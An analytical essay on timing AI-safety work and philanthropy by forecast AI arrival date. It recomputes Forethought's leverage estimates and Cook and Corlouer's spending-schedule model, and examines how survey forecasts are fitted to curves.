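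The date when a person has the most leverage can differ between the two kinds of work. The example below uses Taylor's estimates of the value of the future, with a correction explained later. The other inputs are invented.

| If AI research is automated by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk removed (percentage points) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Value of a future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
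| Takeover impact | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Improvement in that future (points out of 100) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of avoiding takeover | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Trajectory impact | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

This researcher has the most leverage over takeover if automation comes in 2027, even though the future is worth more in the 2035 scenario. For trajectory work, the researcher has the most leverage if automation comes in 2045, because humanity is then most likely to survive and benefit from a better trajectory.

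### What a future without takeover is worth

To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance that it turns out close to the best possible. They each estimate humanity's chance of getting past each of four obstacles, assuming that there has been no AI takeover and that humanity has already got past the obstacles higher in the table.

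| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Empowering good-enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |
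| Product, recomputed | 0.210, 0.275, 0.157 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Values are good enough if people who held them would end up with near-best values after careful reflection. Reflection fails if, for example, people lock in their values too early. Aggregation fails if people with different values can't strike bargains that suit them all, perhaps because some make threats.

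In Taylor's published totals, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario. In MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario therefore has the same leverage as removing 1.29 to 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario. The ratios are 1.31 and 1.56 when calculated from the unrounded products.

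Taylor's total for 2045 appears to be wrong. The four listed factors multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Using 0.157 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from a factor of 1.93 to 1.75 but doesn't change the order of the three dates.

MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because of the row for good-enough values. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have such values. A difference that affects all three dates equally doesn't change which date has the most leverage, but it affects the choice between the two kinds of work. On Taylor's figures, with a 75% chance of avoiding takeover, a one-point improvement in the 2035 future is worth 2.7 times as much as a one-point cut in takeover risk. On MacAskill's, it is worth 11 times as much. But one point is a larger proportional improvement on MacAskill's figures, so it is presumably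 harder to achieve.

The fifth factor is the chance of a near-best future once people have overcome all four obstacles. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how it varies by date, so they set it to 1. The totals are therefore more useful for comparing dates than for estimating how good the future will be.

### Why 2035 comes out ahead

The speed of progress after automation is one reason to prefer a later date. AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these routes and companies will probably automate it first, so an early arrival probably means a faster takeoff. If each improvement in AI is harder to make than people expected, that can both delay arrival and slow takeoff. In the forecast published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt also expects early automation to go with a faster takeoff.

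A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to find solutions using AI systems that are still under human control. Forethought expects this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to avoid if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and war. It should help less with the gradual corruption of people's values.

But arrival in the 2030s might not give institutions much time either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes deliberately conservative assumptions and puts the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Institutions would then have only a few years between near-full automation and this increase.

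Later arrival also gives the world 8 to 18 more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. AI at roughly today's level would have time to spread, which could improve government decisions but also fill public debate with misinformation. Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

A later arrival of superintelligence also leaves more time for an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. This has little effect on the totals, because the chance of avoiding other catastrophes is only two percentage points lower for arrival in 2045 than in 2027 in Taylor's estimates, and three points lower in MacAskill's.

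According to the note, an early arrival lowers the value of the future mainly by raising the risk of extreme power concentration. But in the table, the row for that risk makes the 2035 future only 5% more valuable than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 8% on MacAskill's. The row for good-enough values adds 14% and 22%, and the row for reflection and aggregation adds 10% and 21%. Those two rows probably include some of the effect of concentrated power, since rule by 100 people doesn't count as extreme concentration but makes it less likely that anyone in power has good values. Even so, most of the 2035 future's advantage comes from these two rows, whose numbers Taylor calls "illegible guesses".

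Taylor gives enough detail to recompute the power row. That row depends on whether a US or a Chinese project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
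| Extreme concentration if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Total risk of extreme concentration | 24% | 21% | 27% |

About four-fifths of the risk in the 2027 scenario comes from a coup in a dominant United States, while about nine-tenths of the risk in the 2045 scenario comes from Chinese dominance. The totals match Taylor's published figures for 2027 and 2035, but for 2045 they imply a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration, and Taylor lists 75%.

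### The assumption about China

A reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead if AI takes longer. The reader suggested that the authors may think the US has been lucky so far and expect its luck to end.

The note gives good reasons to expect the US lead to become less secure if takeoff comes later. The US has the leading companies today and controls the supply chain for advanced chips, but with more time Chinese companies could overtake the US ones and China could learn to make such chips itself. A late takeoff is also more likely to depend on producing chips in huge numbers, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. But these reasons don't show that China's chance of a decisive advantage should rise as far as 50%.

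We can test how much depends on this by holding China's chance at 10% for all three dates and adding the difference to the US's chance. Taylor's figure for the chance of avoiding extreme concentration then rises to 88% in the 2035 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one. The 2035 future becomes worth 1.43 times as much as the 2027 one, up from 1.31. It also remains worth much more than the 2045 future, because Taylor's estimates for values and reflection are still lower for 2045 than for 2035.

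Some of that fall may also be due to China. Taylor thinks liberal democracy is more likely in the 2035 scenario, and MacAskill says that good-enough values are much less likely if China gets ahead. If neither row got worse after 2035, the 2045 and 2035 futures would be worth about the same (0.305 and 0.300). Someone who rejects the assumption about China therefore has more reason to favour later dates.

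The US lead in the early scenario is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If this doubled China's chance of a decisive advantage in the 2027 scenario to 20% and lowered the US chance by the same amount, Taylor's value for that future would fall only from 0.210 to 0.203, because the coup risk in a dominant US was already high. If theft instead left neither country with a decisive advantage, extreme concentration would become less likely, though war might become more likely.

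### Workers and funders

A worker and a funder who agree on the value of the future can still have the most leverage at different dates, because they differ in how much takeover risk they can remove.

Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start immediately, but they can't save this year's working hours for 2035. To have more leverage in the 2027 scenario, they need to remove about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much risk as they would in the 2035 scenario. Forethought finds this plausible because early work is more neglected and there is probably more risk to remove, since governments and other funders would have longer to prepare for a later arrival.

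Money that funders don't spend now can grow. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10–25% a year. The upper figure comes from committed funds, which rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, or to $29.5 billion without the money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The note calculates growth of 24% a year without FTX, but over the six years from 2015 to 2021 the rate is closer to 20%.

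If a fund grew 10% a year, it would be 2.1 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A dollar spent in the 2027 scenario would then have to remove about three times as much risk as one spent in the 2035 scenario. With 25% annual growth, the dollar spent in the 2027 scenario would have to remove eight or nine times as much.

With more time, funders can also start organisations and train people to run them. If takeoff is slow, funders may be able to pay for large numbers of AIs that do research at a human level and are still under control. A funder can't easily hire a thousand good human researchers, but once one AI can do a job, many copies can do it equally well.

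The growth isn't guaranteed, and it matters less if others' spending grows just as fast and returns diminish. According to the note, investments in AI companies will probably do best if AI comes early, because a later arrival leaves time for a slump or for other companies to overtake today's leaders. A funder who holds these shares might therefore have the most money if AI comes early, when there is the least time to spend it.

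### Leverage over the longer future

Trajectory work is useful only if humanity avoids AI takeover, and Taylor and MacAskill think the chance of avoiding it is higher if AI comes later. More people will have worked on the problem and learned more about it, and takeoff will probably be slower. The main counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe. Companies train it first on human writing, which gives it a good understanding of human values, and an early superintelligence would probably come from the same methods. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to align.

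How much this favours later dates depends on how dangerous an early arrival would be. If the takeover risk from an early arrival is 10%, a safer, later arrival can increase the leverage of trajectory work by a factor of at most 1.11. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a much higher risk, conditional on AI companies failing to take proactive steps. If a takeover within three years requires AI research to be automated first, the risk given such early automation is at least as high. Trajectory work would then have at least 1.7 times the leverage in a later scenario with an 85% chance of avoiding takeover, if it improved the future by the same amount in both cases.

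But Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether people could improve the future more or less if AI comes later. They would understand the problem better, since researchers have only recently analysed some of the dangers in depth, including AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence. However, people concerned about these dangers might have less say in how AI is developed. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, which makes those companies more likely to take up unusual concerns such as the welfare of digital minds. That influence would probably shrink if a government took over AI development, and even more if the leading project were Chinese.

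In the researcher's example, 2045 would lose its lead over 2035 if the improvement achievable in 2045 were 12% smaller, and its lead over 2027 if it were 29% smaller. A 29% drop in influence over eighteen years seems quite possible, so the recommendation to aim trajectory work at late scenarios is tentative. Greenblatt doubts that such work has more leverage if AI comes late.

The estimates for takeover work are also fragile. Taylor and MacAskill had expected the value of the future to be highest if AI came late, because early scenarios seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds while making the estimates, partly because they hadn't fully appreciated China's role. They say a slightly different model, or estimates made "on a different day", could easily have put the 2027 future first. On Taylor's figures, that would require raising the 2027 chance of good-enough values by about eight percentage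 points and the chance of avoiding reflection and aggregation failures by just over seven.

### Adding the probabilities

To turn these leverage figures into priority weights, a planner has to multiply each one by the probability of its scenario. Multiplying by decision importance as well would count the value at stake twice, because both kinds of impact already include it.

The probabilities depend on what counts as full automation, which the note doesn't define. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) uses the point at which firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. Greenblatt uses a slowdown of about 5%, and gives a 26% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2028. He gives 30% for his weaker milestone, the comparison with the AI of 2020. Cotra warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of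 people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

The planner also has to decide which scenario covers an arrival between the three dates, such as 2030. The planner could assign each arrival to the nearest date. The 2027 scenario would then cover everything up to the end of 2031, the 2035 scenario 2032 to 2040, and the 2045 scenario anything later. Under this rule, a lognormal curve fitted to Greenblatt's early-2026 forecast gives the three scenarios probabilities of roughly 55%, 30% and 15%. A curve through Ord's figures, which are for the later milestone of transformative AI, gives 23%, 32% and 45%.

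The November 2026 forecasts by Mowshowitz and by Lifland and colleagues put far more probability on the early scenario. An invented forecast of 85% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 5% for 2045 represents such views, with some allowance for a slowdown.

The table below combines these probabilities with the leverage figures from the researcher's example. It also includes a hypothetical funder who could reduce takeover risk by 0.5 points in the 2027 scenario and by 1 point in each of the others. Each cell lists the priority weights for 2027, 2035 and 2045, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

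| Forecast | Researcher, takeover | Funder, takeover | Researcher, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | 36%, 43%, 21% | 13%, 47%, 39% | 18%, 32%, 50% |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | 64%, 30%, 5% | 35%, 50%, 15% | 48%, 33%, 19% |
| November 2026 (invented) | 89%, 9%, 2% | 72%, 22%, 6% | 81%, 12%, 7% |

On Ord's forecast, funders should give most weight to 2035 and trajectory workers to 2045, which matches the note's recommendations based on leverage alone. On Greenblatt's forecast, trajectory workers should aim at 2027 instead, because it is almost four times as likely as 2045, which has only 1.4 times the leverage. On the November forecast, all three planners should give most weight to 2027. Each planner's leverage varies by at most a factor of 3.3 across the scenarios, whereas the odds of 2027 against 2045 range from about 1 to 2 on Ord's forecast to 17 to 1 on the November one.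 For most people, the forecast will therefore matter more than the leverage estimates.

The boundaries between scenarios can matter just as much. If the 2027 scenario covers only arrivals by the end of 2027, and the 2035 scenario covers 2028 to 2035, Greenblatt's probabilities become 16% for 2027, 58% for 2035 and 26% for 2045. The researcher working on takeover would then give 68% of the weight to 2035 and 22% to 2027, with the same forecast and leverage. An arrival in 2029 would count as a 2035 scenario, although the world would probably look much more like 2027. A planner who expects AI around 2030 should estimate leverage for that date separately.

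People can also do less in the early scenario now than when the note appeared. The end of 2027 was 23 months away then, and in early December 2026 it is less than 13 months away. If the risk a researcher can remove is proportional to the time left, the 1.5 points in the example fall to 0.83, while the 1 point for 2035 falls only to 0.91. The researcher then has more leverage in the 2035 scenario, and should aim at 2027 only if arrival in 2027 is at least 1.4 times as likely as arrival in 2035. It is about 1.8 times as likely on Greenblatt's early-2026 forecast and 8.5 times as likely on the November one, but less likely on Ord's.

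## A funder's budget: Cook and Corlouer's model

With the Forethought comparison, a funder has to guess how much takeover risk a dollar would remove at each date. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, derive an answer from a model of a funder's whole budget. In their model, the funder decides how much to spend each year to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, and the best schedule implies a weight for each arrival date. They don't define AGI, but they use a forecast from the website Metaculus as a reference point, and its median was then 2040.

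### From money to a chance of success

In Cook and Corlouer's model, one funder controls all the money for work on AI risk. The funder can spend it on research, which includes safety knowledge and skilled people, or on influence over whoever develops AGI, and any unspent money grows. Research and influence combine into preparedness. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

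If research is the only thing the funder can buy, the model reduces to four equations:

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

Q(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

| Symbol | Meaning | Cook's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| M | Money | $4 billion at the start |
| r | Yearly growth of unspent money | 20%, falling to 8.5% |
| x | Yearly spending | The funder's choice |
| R | Stock of research | Calculated from past spending |
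| η | How much more research extra spending buys | 0.3 |
| R₀ and l | Research needed for a 50% chance of success, and steepness of the curve | Depends on difficulty |
| Q(t) | Chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t* | Calculated |
| p(t) | Probability density of AGI arriving at time *t* | The user's forecast |
| d | Yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes | 2% |
| U | Discounted chance of success, which the funder maximises | Calculated |

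With an η of 0.3, doubling a year's spending buys only 23% more research. With a *d* of 2%, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk published the model, and the formula for Q on its website lacks the "1 ÷". That must be a misprint, because it would put every chance of success above 100%.

The full model adds influence, half of which is gone in under three years, while research takes about 23 years to lose half its value. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook guesses that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and will eventually buy only 2% as much. Another input sets how well research can make up for a lack of influence.

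### The slope rule

Write S for preparedness, which is the same as R in the simple version. The slope of a logistic curve is l × Q × (1 − Q), so a small addition ΔS to preparedness at time *t* is worth

p(t) × e^(−dt) × l × Q(t) × (1 − Q(t)) × ΔS

Dividing this by its total over all dates gives the priority weight by arrival date. The slope is the leverage. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, the weight needs no separate term for importance.

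| Chance of success without the extra work | Q(1 − Q) | Relative to 50% | Gain from doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.36 | 8.2 points |
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.75 | 15.0 points |
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 | 16.7 points |

A little extra preparedness is worth 6.5 times as much at a 50% chance of success as at 4%. The curve relating preparedness to the chance of success is symmetrical, so the same addition is worth as little at 96% as at 4%. Below 50%, each addition also makes the next one more valuable, which gives a large funder a reason to concentrate money on scenarios where it can reach the steep part of the curve, around 50%.

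Steepness can matter as much as the starting chance. Cook and Corlouer's easy case starts at 25% with a steepness *l* of 0.20, and their hard case starts at 4% with an *l* of 0.05, so the initial slope is about 20 times as high in the easy case. To reach even odds, a funder in the hard case needs to add nearly 12 times as much preparedness as one in the easy case.

Q should cover only the cases that the funder could change. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 45% chance of going well whatever anyone does, a 45% chance of going badly whatever anyone does, and a 10% chance of depending on the work, with even odds of success in that case. Their overall chance of success is 50%, but extra work has only a tenth of the leverage that the table suggests. This lower leverage doesn't affect the best schedule if the shares of the three cases are the same at every date. But early scenarios deserve less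 weight if they include more hopeless cases.

The ratios also depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes instead that safety research cuts the hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe. If H is the total hazard over the dangerous period, the chance of success, Q, is e^(−H). Cutting H by 1% then raises Q by about 0.01 × Q × ln(1 ÷ Q). Q × ln(1 ÷ Q) is 0.13 when Q is 4% and 0.35 when Q is 50%, so the 4% scenario has 37% of the leverage of the 50% scenario, compared with 15% on the logistic curve.

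### Betting on late or early arrival

Suppose AGI arrives in either 3 or 15 years, and the chance of success is 50% if it arrives late. The extra 12 years of discounting reduce the late scenario's weight by 21%. The table shows how likely early arrival must be for extra preparedness to be worth more in the early scenario than in the late one.

| Chance of success if AGI arrives early | Threshold with a logistic curve | Threshold with Gan's hazard |
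|---|---|---|
| 4% | 84% | 68% |
| 10% | 69% | 54% |
| 25% | 51% | 44% |

Someone who thinks early arrival is 75% likely, but sees only a 4% chance of success if it happens, should bet on the late scenario under the first curve and the early scenario under the second. Nobody has good evidence about which curve is right.

Early spending is rarely a pure bet on AI arriving early, because some early work still helps later, as Greenblatt argues. At Cook's rates, research completed by year 3 keeps 70% of its value in year 15, but influence keeps only 5%, so spending on influence now is almost entirely a bet on early arrival.

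Cook and Corlouer find that a funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save for a late arrival. In their example, the median AGI arrival date is 2030 and the chance of success starts at 0.1%, where leverage is 250 times lower than at 50%. Saving makes sense because a few decades of growth would bring the steep part of the curve within reach. Saving also requires a low discount rate and influence that either stays affordable or matters little. If no affordable amount of work would ever reach the steep part, the funder should spend more steadily.

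Betting on early AGI by spending heavily now can make sense even if a funder's median date for AGI is 2050. If research can't replace influence, and influence fades quickly or soon becomes expensive, a funder who waits may be unable to buy enough of it later. In that case, spending heavily now mostly helps if AGI comes early, but that is when the money can achieve most. Cook and Corlouer think this bet deserves more investigation because it is available only now.

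### What the model recommended in 2022

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their AI risk money a year. The table gives the model's average yearly spending for 2022–2030, followed by the gain in the discounted chance of success compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%, gain 37.6% | 18%, gain 18.4% | 15%, gain 11.8% |
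| Medium | 30%, gain 39.3% | 12%, gain 14.9% | 10%, gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35%, gain 12.3% | 8%, gain 5.9% | 5%, gain 1.6% |

These gains are proportional, so a 39.3% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. A hard problem calls for higher spending on the table's shortest timeline, where AGI is likely by 2030 and there is no time to save, but lower spending on its longest, where the median is 2050, so that the money can grow until it is enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

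The simpler policy of spending only the yearly growth, so that the total stays constant, usually comes within 5–15% of the best schedule. In a later simulation that treated nearly every input as uncertain, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. The best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards, though the simulation used few samples.

Each year's spending has its own strongly diminishing returns, so the budget as a whole doesn't have increasing returns despite the S-shaped curve. Halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 67%. Over that range each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, close to the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed.

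A second model is better suited to people and organisations. They build up skills, contacts and trust, and can use these up ("crunching") on work that helps immediately but loses 39% of its value in a year. They should use up 5–10% of this capacity a year if the median AI timeline is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

The user has to supply about 40 inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The model largely ignores research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AGI arrives late. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that AI doesn't speed up safety research. A reader added that a funder who controls only part of the money has to predict how other funders will respond, which makes this a game theory problem.

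### A spending rate by hand

A special case is simple enough to solve without a computer. Suppose AGI arrives at a constant rate *h* per year and the slope of the success curve barely changes. Research bought in a given year helps only if AGI arrives afterwards, so the value of a new unit falls at the rate h + d. If other people's spending also makes it less valuable or more expensive, add that rate, *g*. Setting the value of spending a dollar equal to the value of saving it gives the share of remaining money to spend per year:

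share = (h + d + g − ηr) ÷ (1 − η)

The table uses Cook's values for *d* and η and a growth rate *r* of 10%.

| Median wait for AGI | h | Share if g = 0 | Share if g = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 48% | 60% |
| 8 years | 8.7% | 11% | 22% |
| 18 years | 3.9% | 4% | 16% |
| 28 years | 2.5% | 2% | 14% |

The last three rows match the medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 as seen from 2022. Without competition, the shares are much lower than Cook and Corlouer's. But the price of influence in their inputs rose at a rate of about 8% between 2017 and 2022, and at 8% the shares come close to their easy row of 25%, 18% and 15%. Rising prices may therefore explain much of their recommendation, although in their model only influence gets more expensive.

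Michael Dickens had built a simpler model that sets spending once a decade, and it recommends lower rates than Cook and Corlouer's. If the median forecast for AGI is ten years away, the recommended rate is about 5% a year in the first decade. For a median of 2050, it peaks at about 3% a year, and for a median a century away, it is zero for the first 50 years. The main difference is that money left over after AGI still has value in Dickens's model, as long as humanity survives. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and recommended spending per decade was far higher, in some cases the whole budget.

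Dickens (2026) uses a different rule for his own donations, described in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. If he knew the date of the singularity, after which he assumes his money won't matter, he would give an equal amount each year until then. Because he doesn't know the date, he divides his money among the possible dates in proportion to their probability. If the singularity is equally likely to come in 5 or 10 years, he spreads half the money over 5 years and half over 10, so he gives 15% of the original sum each year for the first five years and 5% each year for the next five.

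With a median of seven years, the rule starts at around 20%, whichever of two common curves Dickens fits. It weights each date by its probability alone and leaves out differences in leverage and investment returns. One reader objected that funds betting on AI might return 50–100% a year. Dickens, who assumes about 5% after inflation, replied that a few excellent years are weak evidence that such returns will continue.

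### Funding assumptions that have failed

Cook and Corlouer estimated that $32.3 billion was available, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. FTX collapsed weeks later. Fortune (2022) reported that the board of FTX's charitable Future Fund had resigned, saying it expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants.

Removing Bankman-Fried's wealth leaves $15.3 billion. If 15% of that was for AI risk, the share Cook assumed for the total, the budget was about $2.3 billion instead of $4 billion. The past growth rate falls by a larger proportion. Cook put it at 21% a year, starting from $10 billion in 2015, but over seven years it comes to about 18% a year, or 6% without Bankman-Fried's wealth. In the model, a smaller budget and slower growth both lower the recommended spending rate.

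Money has come from other sources since the 2022 model. Coefficient Giving's forecast of $1 billion in AI safety grants for 2026 equals a quarter of that model's whole budget. Much more may follow from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 scenario model, puts the gross assets at $311–360 billion but projects that $6.84 billion a year will reach strictly defined AI safety work. The yearly figure is much smaller because owners can't sell yet, give slowly, or support other causes.

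Cook and Corlouer modelled a different kind of growth, in which new money arrives in proportion to what funders already have. They tried adding a steady flow from new donors and doubted that it would change their advice much. But the 2026 scenarios have a jump in 2028, when more shares become easy to sell. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that the money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. If so, returns will diminish more sharply in those years than a constant η allows.

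Cook and Corlouer's range of forecasts is also out of date. Even their shortest forecast had a median eight years away, while the median in the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is only about a year away. None of the nine cases in Cook and Corlouer's table fits a funder who accepts that forecast.

### What a better forecast is worth

The follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimates how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong AGI date. It compares a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. Each row below shows the discounted chance of success under one spending schedule.

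| Schedule | If the short forecast is right | If the medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the short forecast | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| Best for the medium forecast | 17.8% | 17.2% |

A funder who is wrongly certain of the medium forecast gains 20% by correcting the mistake. One who is wrongly certain of the short forecast gains 35%, presumably because money spent too early can't be recovered. The post's summary lists gains of 40% and 20% and appears to swap the two cases, since Cook also says the largest gains go to people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines.

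The four figures imply that a funder choosing only between these schedules would do better with the short one if they were more than 56% confident in the short forecast. At exactly 56%, learning for certain which forecast is right would raise the expected chance of success by 11%. This is the largest possible gain from such knowledge at any level of confidence, and a compromise schedule would reduce it.

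Cook finds almost no gain from correcting a funder's confidence in the short forecast by less than 10 percentage points, or even from 40% to 60%. Near the best schedule, small changes in spending hardly affect the result, so the loss from an error in confidence grows roughly with the square of the error. By that rule, an error of 10 points causes about a hundredth of the loss from an error of 100 points. The rule is approximate because in some ranges a small change in confidence shifts the best schedule far towards early spending.

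A clear warning shortly before AGI arrives could be worth more. In the 2022 model, spending 10% of the remaining money during a six-month warning period raises the discounted chance of success by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raises it by 56%. But a reader found that the value of this late spending depends on the unit in which money is counted. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies early research by 63 and late research by 2. The main results avoid this problem because they assume no spending after a warning.

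### Spending before or during the takeoff

More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether funders need to spend their money before AGI arrives. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and donors could hire AIs instead of people. MacAskill's main worry is that learning to give well may take years of real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can shorten.

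In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors give about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30–50% would be better, mainly because other donors already own the same investments. A billion dollars might be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If it grew tenfold, it would be $10 billion among a trillion dollars a year, or 1%. The tenfold return doesn't raise the donor's share of funding, because other donors' investments grow tenfold too. That share falls because other donors become able to give money they can't give yet, worth $100 billion a year before that growth.

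Under the spending formula, ignoring diminishing returns, saving is better only if *r* is greater than *h* + *d* + *g*. A tenfold return over three years means an *r* of 77%. With a median wait of two years, *h* + *d* is 37%, so saving is better if nothing else changes. But if other donors' money also grows at 77% and a donation's impact is proportional to its share of the total, *g* is 77% too, and giving now is better. MacAskill can reply that AGI doesn't make the money useless, so *h* should be lower.

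Carol N also notes that saving makes more sense for someone who, like MacAskill, puts trajectory work ahead of preventing extinction. Mowshowitz thinks saving is a bad bet because, by the time the savings are spent, people will either have lost control or have plenty of funding. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) and *we need unhobbled donors* also argue for giving before the new money arrives. MacAskill and Davidson themselves consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

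When a whole society spends on safety, people have to consume less, a cost that Cook and Corlouer's funder doesn't face. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, weighs that cost against the value people place on their own lives. In the baseline, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best level averages above 8% and is at least 1% in most cases. Jones's risk curve falls fastest with the first dollar, so unlike the S-shaped curve, it isn't a reason to wait until a large effort is affordable.

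Gan looks at timing within the takeoff, over 18 months in which an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and more capable AI. Safety research that uses computing power taken from customers should come early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. In Gan's scenarios this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The total hazard falls by nearly half in both cases, but the risk falls by 24 percentage points in the first and only 11 in the second. A donor who follows MacAskill's advice and waits for the takeoff would then have to spend very quickly.

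## One set of forecasts, several curves: how shape changes the weight

All these calculations need a probability for every possible arrival date, but forecasters usually give only two or three points. Someone has to draw a curve through the points and, if there are several forecasters, combine their curves. These choices barely matter for some purposes, but they can matter more than anything else for a priority weight. If leverage falls as the wait gets longer, one survey of AI researchers can support planning for AI in less than a month or in 37 years, depending on how this is done.

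### What the researchers answered

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Grace (2025), who led the survey, explains in *FAQ* that it contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues and randomly assigned them different versions of its questions. Half estimated how likely a milestone was by certain years, while the others estimated the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

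The survey also described the final milestone in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers collected in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) were far apart, even though the two milestones are nearly the same, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

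| Milestone | Asked for years (10%, 50%, 90%) | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

When forecasters are asked for probabilities instead of years, their forecast wait for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence doubles from 20 years to 40. The wait for a 10% chance doubles from 5 years to 10, which matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival.

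The choice of milestone matters even more. The published medians were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year gap may come from the order of the questions, because respondents considered several specific occupations before considering all of them. Also, only the questions about machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Of the seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date and none gave only the later one.

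### Fitting a curve to each answer

Three points don't show what a respondent thinks about the years in between, so the survey's analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's answers. The curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three.

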